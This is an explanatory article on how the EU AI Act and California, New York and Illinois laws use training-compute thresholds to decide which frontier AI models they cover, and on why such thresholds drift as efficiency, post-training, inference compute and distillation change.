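# How AI laws decide which systems to cover, and how that decision can be kept up to date

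## How a law decides which AI systems it covers

Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on very broad collections of data and then adapt them to many kinds of work. The statutes call them *foundation models* or *general-purpose AI models*. The laws require some developers to publish safety plans, assess the risks of their models and report serious incidents, but most developers have none of these duties. Each law therefore needs a rule that determines which models and companies it covers, and those models and companies are the law's *regulatory scope*.

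The rule is hard to write because nobody can tell how dangerous a model is just by inspecting it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, is an example. In the statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature cited the risks of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It then defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

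A developer could not use the definition of catastrophic risk to find out whether the law applies to its model. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, developers cannot readily predict what the most advanced models will be able to do, and may not know even after building them. The California legislature therefore made coverage depend on how much computation went into the model and how much revenue the company has. Once a company is covered, the definition of catastrophic risk governs what it must assess.

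President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, used both approaches. Its main definition covered models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts to make weapons. A second definition, meant to apply only until the Department of Commerce wrote technical conditions, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A company could check whether its model met the second definition with simple arithmetic, while checking the first would have taken a research programme.

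A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a law uses in place of the danger. A *threshold* is the value of the proxy at which duties begin, and a *trigger* is the event or fact that brings a model or company into scope. SB 53 has more than one trigger. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take more than 10^26 operations, well before anyone knows what the model can do. The company must publish a transparency report on the model later, when it makes the model available to others.

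Any proxy will cover some systems that do not pose the danger (*over-inclusion*) and miss some that do (*under-inclusion*). Which error is more common can depend on a single conjunction, as two versions of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, show. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if it used more than 10^26 operations *or* used enough that one could reasonably expect it to match a 2024 model that used that many. The second condition was meant to catch capable models that needed little computation. The final version covered a model if it used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted models that needed a lot of computation but had become cheap to train. At the time, the cost condition made no difference, because 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million.

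The legislature openly accepted some under-inclusion in SB 53. In the bill's findings, it said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, in which case "additional legislation may be needed".

### Counting operations

*Training compute*, the proxy in all of these laws, is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. It is a quantity and not a speed. (Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, confusingly written FLOPS.)

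For an ordinary language model, a rule of thumb gives the total from two figures that some developers publish:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, adding 4 more.

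Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European Union (EU) threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold that the American states use. By this estimate, the model passed the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the way through its training, and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach the American one.

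PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a similar example from the European Commission's guidelines, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, matching the formula. Developers may also calculate compute by tracking the use of their chips, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which works out to about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip.

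The formula is an approximation. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N has to be the number in use. The formula also leaves out any training after the first large run, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning (training by reward), which SB 53 counts towards the total. Two competent engineers could get somewhat different totals for the same model, but the difference matters only if the model is close to the threshold.

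### Four things a threshold can measure

Compute is one of several measures a law can use to decide which AI systems it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in September 2024, sorts these measures into four kinds. The first is properties of the developer, such as head count or revenue. American workplace-safety rules, for example, excuse firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. The second is the money, data, energy or compute used to build the model. The third is properties of the model itself, such as its score in a test of finding software vulnerabilities. US law similarly limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. The fourth is impact. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least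 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to start from the quantity that fits the purpose of the law. A law meant to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or making biological weapons, should then use the model's test results. Most such laws use compute instead, in good part because quantities closer to the harm can only be measured later. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but test results exist only once there is a model to test, and impact shows only after release. A legislator can hardly demand care over training data from a company that learns it is covered a year after training ended.

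Someone also has to be able to check whether a system is covered. There are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, and the firms that run data centres may be able to confirm a developer's figure. Outsiders can rerun a capability test, but experts do not yet agree on which tests to trust. Under an earlier AI rule in New York, companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, which Bommasani and colleagues say led to "widespread null compliance".

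They would use compute, if at all, only as an easy first filter to find developers who merit a closer look, and never on its own. They are more critical of tests based on general properties of the developer, such as its size. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build a hugely influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are small by some conventional measures, such as head count. A size test could also cover a very large company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

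### The tests in the statutes

California's legislature cited this work in SB 53 but followed it only in part. The law defines a "frontier model" by compute alone, and applies its heavier duties only to companies that also meet a size test of $500 million in annual revenue. The size test does less harm than it would alone, because it applies only to companies that have already passed the compute test. The law therefore excludes a supermarket chain with a chatbot, but it also excludes a small company with a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

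New York and Illinois have copied California's definitions almost word for word. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) once used a compute-based test for large developers, but the legislature replaced it with the revenue figure in 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, covers the act's two signings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) differs more in its duties than in its scope. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* highlights its yearly independent audits, which neither of the other states requires.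 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard, in which case any flaw in the shared definition would have national effect.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51(1), in the July 2026 wording reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to the definition quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. Under the second paragraph of *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities.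 The provision has applied since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*.

| Law | Test for the model | Further test for the company | Dates | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute; or a Commission decision | None | Applies from 2 August 2025 | Eduverse; *Article 51*; artificialintelligenceact.eu |
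| California SB 53, section 22757.11 | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | For "large" developers: more than $500 million gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, affiliates included | Enacted 29 September 2025 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, section 1420, as amended | As in California | As in California | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
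| Illinois SB 315, section 5 | As in California | As in California | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027; safety-framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly; Morrison Foerster; Davis Wright Tremaine |

In the three states, no model below 10^26 operations is in scope, whatever it can do. EU law presumes that a model above 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, but a model below that threshold can still qualify on its capabilities. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds, so EU law presumes that it carries systemic risk, while California law does not class it as a frontier model.

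The European Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Its *General FAQ* bases this figure on the compute typically used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, and adds that the figure is not absolute. A model above it can still fall outside the rules if its developer trained it for one narrow task.

### Goodhart's law, and two ways to break a proxy

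When a law uses compute to decide which AI systems it covers, compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions built on nested proxies easily stop serving their purpose, and cites Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If developers' legal duties depend on how much compute they use, they have a reason to adjust that amount to avoid the duties.

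A developer might avoid coverage by stopping a training run just short of 10^26 operations, by training a model in stages and counting each stage separately, or by putting the model in a subsidiary with little revenue. The state laws address the last two by adding later training to the original run and affiliates' revenue to the developer's, but these rules don't stop a developer from training to just below the threshold.

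Ordinary cost-cutting also makes training compute a less reliable proxy for ability. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and better methods later let a competitor reach the same abilities with a quarter of that, 5 × 10^25. The competitor's model is outside the scope of all three state laws, although it can do everything the first one can. This is not strictly an example of Goodhart's law, since the measure would have decayed in the same way if no legislator had made it a target. An anti-avoidance clause can't help either, because the competitor was trying to save money, not avoid the law, so someone has to change the threshold or what it measures.

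A training compute threshold can also cover too many models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and cites unnamed analysts who project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If that projection is roughly right, many of the later models will be well behind the frontier that legislators had in mind.

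How long a legal definition stays useful therefore depends partly on why the proxies lose accuracy, how fast they do so, and who may change the definition. A statute has more democratic legitimacy than an agency's rule and stands up better in court, but an agency can revise its rule far more easily. The EU's legislators called their figure an "initial threshold" in recital 111 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, and gave the Commission power to amend it. In California, New York and Illinois, officials may recommend a new definition, but the old one remains in force until the legislature passes another law.

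## Why a fixed training-compute threshold drifts

Legislators settled on training compute because of a regularity in how AI models learn. A language model in training predicts text, and its *loss* is a number for how bad its predictions are. Researchers have fitted formulas called *scaling laws* to the results of past training runs. The loss falls smoothly as a developer adds compute, provided that the model and its training data grow along with it. A common form of the relationship is

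loss ≈ E + k / C^α

where C is the training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Progress along this curve is expensive. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute takes only about 11% off the removable part of the loss. But it is predictable, so a developer can tell roughly how well a model will predict text before paying to train it.

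The model's abilities are much harder to foresee. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, gives the example of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute and kept rising with scale. Some researchers think the scoring method produces jumps like this, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers hides gradual improvement. They may be right, but a nearly correct answer is useless for many purposes, and nobody could have predicted from the compute figure alone when the model would start getting answers right.

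Loss is thus another link in the chain of proxies from compute through capability to risk. Heim and Koessler conclude in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk" because none of the links is perfect. They are still among the main defenders of using compute as a threshold, mostly because of its practical advantages.

### The case for compute

Large training runs take tens of thousands of chips and millions of dollars, so developers plan them in detail and can estimate their compute early. A law can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft.

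Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable. But the developer can lower the compute figure only by using less compute, which produces a weaker model if the methods stay the same.

Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company could confirm the training-compute figure without learning trade secrets, because it can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's design or training data. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures reported by developers and have no independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records would allow a partial check, but they do not cover developers who own their chips, and nobody combines records from different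 providers.

Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares developers with small budgets. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and a run of 10^25 about $7 million. (The $70 million figure is lower than the $100 million in California's SB 1047 because they assumed a low rental price for chips and left out staff and experiments.) A university laboratory will not cross either threshold by accident. California's legislature evidently values the same properties. When the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, it must weigh, among other factors, how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

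### The same ability for less compute

These advantages all concern measurement. They do nothing to keep a given number of operations tied to a given ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation: better model designs, better training methods, better selection of data. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, an ability that takes C operations today will, after t years, take

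C / g^t

Suppose training a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon takes at least 10^26 operations, and a legislature sets its threshold there. If efficiency improves threefold a year, training a model with the same ability will take as little as 10^26 / 27 operations three years later, or about 3.7 × 10^24. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will take as little as 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23.

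| Efficiency gain per year | Compute for the same ability after three years | Time until it takes less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (doubling every nine months) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the model falls below the EU's threshold as well as the American one within three years.

The price of training an equally capable model falls even faster than the compute it requires, because chips also improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips, or grows about 2.7 times in three years. At their price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the compute for the dangerous model would cost about $1 million after three years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and about $120,000 if it improved sixfold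 a year. Many developers that could never have afforded the original model could then train its equivalent without reaching the threshold.

There is no agreed value for g. The nine-month doubling in the table comes from research that *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites for both image classifiers and language models. Whether this older figure understates g for today's models depends largely on whether one measures the drop in compute needed to reach a given loss or to reach a given score on tests of coding or science. The two measures can give very different results, because developers improve models after the first large training run in ways that can raise test scores without changing the underlying model's loss. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

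Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published loss and capability figures for two Claude models in December 2026. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after the first stage of training, but scored 130 and 140 on a composite capability index that Anthropic uses internally. Efficiency would therefore appear to improve much more between the two models if measured by test scores than if measured by loss.

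Estimates also differ because some developers train models more efficiently than others. Estimates based on published methods reflect what an ordinary competent laboratory can do, but the leading companies keep their best methods secret. The most efficient developer matters more than the average one to a legislator who wants to know when a model with a dangerous ability will first be trained with less compute than the threshold.

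The formula assumes steady progress, but actual progress is uneven. A single good idea can deliver several years' average progress at once, and new methods may improve some abilities much more than others. A legislature can therefore use the formula to see that a threshold of 10^26 won't correspond to the same level of capability for long, but not to predict the year in which the threshold will fail.

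### More models over the threshold

Developers are using more compute to train their models, even as the compute needed for a given ability falls. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, mostly because companies have spent more. A fixed threshold that only the largest models exceed today will therefore soon cover ordinary ones. This has already happened at lower levels of compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, counted only two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone.

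Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how the same growth will affect the thresholds now in law. They estimate the world's total supply of compute for AI and then divide it among models of different sizes. They assume the total grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the historical growth in training compute (6.3-fold) and a forecast based on chip production and use (3.4-fold), with the forecast given three times the weight. They also assume that developers use 40% of the total to train models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for those released in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running finished models.

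The same amount of compute could train one enormous model or many medium-sized ones, so the next step is to decide how large the largest model is. Kumar and Manning mostly let the largest run take between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute, roughly the range in the historical data. For the smaller models, they rely on Epoch's records from 2017 to 2023, in which about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Their program fills each band of sizes with models until the compute for that band runs out. For example, if a band has 10^28 FLOP and its models average 5 × 10^26, it holds 20 of them. They ran the program 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities and counted the models above each threshold. The medians are below, with the range that contains 90% of the runs in brackets.

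| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

At the median, 22 models cross the EU threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so a regulator's workload grows by more each year. (A threshold that moved with the largest run would cover a roughly constant number of new models a year.)

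Kumar and Manning projected 23 models above 10^25 for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. Their method also reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% ranges, but they fitted it to data from those same years, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. A later Epoch count, whose newest models date from about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25, which is on course for the 45 projected for the end of that year.

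Epoch's count is uncertain. Epoch rates only 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision and 10 as speculative, and it lists another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be. When a developer publishes too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch often infers it from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

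Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead bases its forecast on how much money developers will put into the largest training run. It predicts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Crowell & Moring's note on the Illinois law attributed the same figures to unnamed analysts. For the start of 2027, Epoch's scenarios range from about 10 models if investment stalls to about 80 if it booms. Kumar and Manning's median for that date is 24. The agreement between the two forecasts is mildly reassuring, but both extrapolate from the same Epoch database, so they could easily both be wrong.

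The number of models in a forecast also differs from the number a regulator would have to deal with. The database contains only notable models, so it misses many of the smaller ones. Of at least 324 models that Epoch thought were likely above 10^23, only 156 counted as notable. Kumar and Manning point out that their totals include models available only in China, which EU law would not cover, and leave out companies that modify another company's model and may take on legal duties by doing so.

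### Too wide and too narrow at once

One of these trends is a reason to lower the threshold, and the other is a reason to raise it. Which change is right depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to catch a fixed dangerous ability, the law should cover the growing number of models above 10^26, because all competent developers will be able to produce the ability at that scale. But after three years of efficiency tripling each year, the law will miss the dangerous models between 3.7 × 10^24 and 10^26.

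If the purpose is to watch the most advanced models, whose abilities nobody has yet explored, the same threshold becomes too low over time. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, the size of the largest training run when it passes, and the largest run grows fourfold a year. Three years later, the largest run is 64 times the threshold, and many of the models the law covers are no longer among the most advanced. Heim and Koessler read the EU's definition as having this purpose. It compares a model with the most advanced ones without naming a date, so they think the threshold should move with the frontier. SB 53 has elements of both purposes, since its findings mention specific catastrophic dangers and a wish to spare smaller companies behind the frontier.

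Heim and Koessler give further reasons to raise a threshold. Research may show that the models in scope pose little risk, or falling compute prices may bring in small companies for which the duties are a heavy burden. Changes in the outside world can be a reason to raise or lower the threshold. A given ability becomes less dangerous if hospitals and power companies get better at withstanding attacks, and more dangerous if more people want to misuse it.

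Even at one point in time and for one purpose, a single threshold can cover models it should leave out and miss models it should cover, because developers differ in how efficiently they use compute and in what they use it for. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, though all three estimates are speculative. A law concerned with cyberattacks has little reason to cover them. A coding model that an efficient developer trained with 8 × 10^24 might deserve far more attention, but it would fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to cover the coding model would also bring in more video generators, and raising it to exclude the video generators would also exclude more coding models.

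### What Anthropic disclosed

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on calculations to argue that the 10^26 FLOP threshold missed models it should cover, because leading developers kept their compute figures secret. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some far less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that these included models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. He expected this to continue as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms. Kaplan repeated the compute claim the same day.

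If the statement is right, the American definitions already go wrong in both ways. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so it passes the compute test for a frontier model. Most of the Claude models of 2026 do not pass it, although they are up to almost two years newer and some were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models had crossed the threshold, but the duties that depend on a model being a frontier model would not apply to the others.

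However, McCandlish gave no total for any particular model, so his statement doesn't show which ones are below the threshold or by how much. He also didn't say how Anthropic counts compute, which could determine whether a model is legally over the threshold. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, and recital 111 of the EU's AI Act also mentions the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A model's first large training run could therefore be under 10^26 operations while its legal total is over.

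No outside body has publicly confirmed the claim either, though one, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has seen relevant data. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal information from August to October 2026. According to a German version of METR's summary in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR had access to figures on training compute, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public still cannot check the total training compute for any model.

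McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively, and the company supports a lower threshold that he expects to affect it more than most of its rivals. That makes the claim more believable than one that would free the company from a duty. But Anthropic sells AI models, so it also benefits from a reputation for efficiency.

The statement also casts some doubt on the forecasts. If Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores, it will tend to overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient developer, because better training methods raise scores just as more compute does. If other companies also get their best results from smaller runs, fewer models will exceed 10^26 than Kumar and Manning or Epoch project. Anthropic may not be typical, though. McCandlish said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their figures.

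### Compute as a first filter

Critics had predicted much of this in 2024. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete. In response, Heim and Koessler accept that she identifies real difficulties and cite her for the point that compute is a crude proxy, but they argue that she misjudges what the thresholds are for and how existing laws use them.

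Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a compute threshold gives companies one more reason to use less compute, which they would try to do anyway because it costs money. American law regulates banks according to their capital, but banks generally want to grow, so few will shrink to escape the rules. Ball thought that AI regulators would then have two bad options. They could raise the threshold along with the frontier, but the law would then cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones reached the same abilities unregulated soon afterwards. Or they could leave it at 10^26 and eventually regulate much of the industry.

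Some of Ball's evidence concerns model size rather than training compute. He cites a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one eighteenth as many parameters, but a small model trained on a great deal of text can use as much compute as a large one. He is still right on his main point, which is that efficiency gains arrive constantly, many of them are public, and they add up.

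The usual reply is that compute should serve only as a first filter, a condition Bommasani and colleagues also set. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from 2024, describes a two-stage system in which developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and regulators restrict only the models found to have them. The article argues that without the first stage, every start-up would have to run expensive tests on every model, and nearly all the tests would find nothing. Heim and Koessler compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. They also suggest that duties based on a cruder proxy should be cheaper and less final. A threshold could reasonably trigger a notification or a security precaution that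 the developer may drop if the model proves harmless, but it should generally not determine which safety measures the developer must keep.

This is closer to Ball's position than the articles' titles suggest. He would stop using compute thresholds to trigger regulation of models, but he accepts reporting requirements at the frontier and wants better testing standards. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much regulation, beyond reporting, a crude compute threshold can justify.

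The reply works well against over-inclusion. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some time and money on tests, and the second stage then exempts it. The reply is much weaker against under-inclusion, because a model that the first stage misses never reaches the second. In 2024 that risk seemed small. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so new dangers would probably appear above the threshold first. But if McCandlish's statement is accurate, a 10^26 threshold misses some frontier models.

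The article anticipates that developers might come to rely less on the first large training run. It suggests that a law could then count the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for running the model, or that it could cover any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It calls this last option "a bit of a fudge", because someone would have to judge the similarity, and a developer could no longer count operations to find out whether the law covers its model.

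## Post-training, inference and distillation as substitutes for training compute

When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first large training run, known as *pre-training*, used 90–99% of a language model's training compute, according to a joint 2025 article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Developers have since shifted part of the work from pre-training to other methods. They train models further by trial and error, let them compute for longer before they answer, and use large models to train small ones. These methods make models better or cheaper to run, so developers would use them even if no law mentioned compute.

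Lowering the threshold from time to time would be enough if the only change were more efficient pre-training, but Epoch AI doubts that it is enough now, because researchers poorly understand how much capability each new use of compute adds and how the uses affect one another. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, also reports that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. It adds that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

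### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. It suits mathematics and programming particularly well because a machine can often check the answer. Developers use it to teach models to work through a problem in steps, which Epoch AI calls reasoning training. Generating the attempts, scoring them and adjusting the parameters all use compute.

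Post-training can produce very large gains for the compute it uses. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, improved its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that this took about one-fifth of the compute used to pre-train the underlying model. The model's compute total would therefore have risen by about 20% under a rule that counts all training, but not at all under a rule that counts only pre-training.

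OpenAI's o1 is a better-known example, but a less clear one. It scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o scored 48%, and 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, where GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would barely have changed the scores. But o1 also computes for longer on each question, so training accounts for only part of the difference, and it is not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

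Epoch AI found that the compute used for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at 10% of pre-training compute would catch up in about four to seven months. Growth must then slow, because reasoning training would otherwise soon need more compute than the developer has, so extending the trend doesn't give reasoning training's current share. Published breakdowns don't give it either. When Erben, Negele and colleagues wrote in 2025, DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared details of how it divided its compute. The figures for o1 and R1-Zero are from the first generation of reasoning models and are probably too low for current ones.

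### More computation per answer

A trained model can also use more compute each time it answers, by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by making many separate attempts and picking one. Game-playing programs used extra compute in play long before language models did. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played Go far better when it could search through possible moves than when it relied on its trained network alone.

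The arithmetic of repeated attempts shows both the power of the method and its limits. If a model solves a programming problem in a fraction p of its attempts, and a test program reliably recognises a correct solution, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success, and 45 attempts give a 90% chance. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, it takes about 693 attempts to reach an even chance. If the chance is zero, more attempts don't help, so the extra compute is useful only if the trained model already has some ability at the task.

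Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training when the model answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 when it reasons at length or samples many answers. This hundredfold saving is illustrative rather than measured, and it can't hold for all tasks.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) explains why the exchange rate varies. In its mathematical model, which reproduces a pattern seen in experiments, each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. If one such increase raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, reaching 70% takes a further hundredfold increase. How much accuracy improves, and which method works best, depends on the difficulty of the task and the strength of the underlying model. Scientific reasoning, coding and long-range planning benefit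 most, because they take many steps and a correct answer is much harder to produce than to check. In many earlier uses of language models, checking an answer was about as hard as producing one, and the small gain in accuracy often did not justify the extra compute.

Replacing training compute with inference compute saves more when fewer answers are needed. A developer that trains a model with 10^24 operations instead of 10^26 saves 9.9 × 10^25 operations. If matching the larger model then takes an extra 10^17 operations per answer (roughly 500,000 more tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters), the saving is gone after about a billion answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, but someone who needs a few thousand very good answers, for drug research or for finding software vulnerabilities, never will. The substitution therefore best suits uses that need a small number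 of valuable answers, and some dangerous uses are of this kind.

A training total includes none of this compute. It also leaves out the tools a developer builds around a model, such as a web browser or a place to run code, although Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them.

### Distillation and reuse

Distillation trains a small *student* model to imitate a larger *teacher* model. In the strict form, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities are more informative than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. In a looser form, the student trains on text that the teacher generated, known as synthetic data.

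An early example of distillation was DistilBERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT was small by today's standards, and these percentages may not carry over to current models. But distillation is now common among leading developers, mainly because small models answer faster and cost less to run. Meta, for example, distilled the small and medium versions of Llama 4 from a much larger model called Behemoth. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text generated by GPT-4o, and generating synthetic data took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget.

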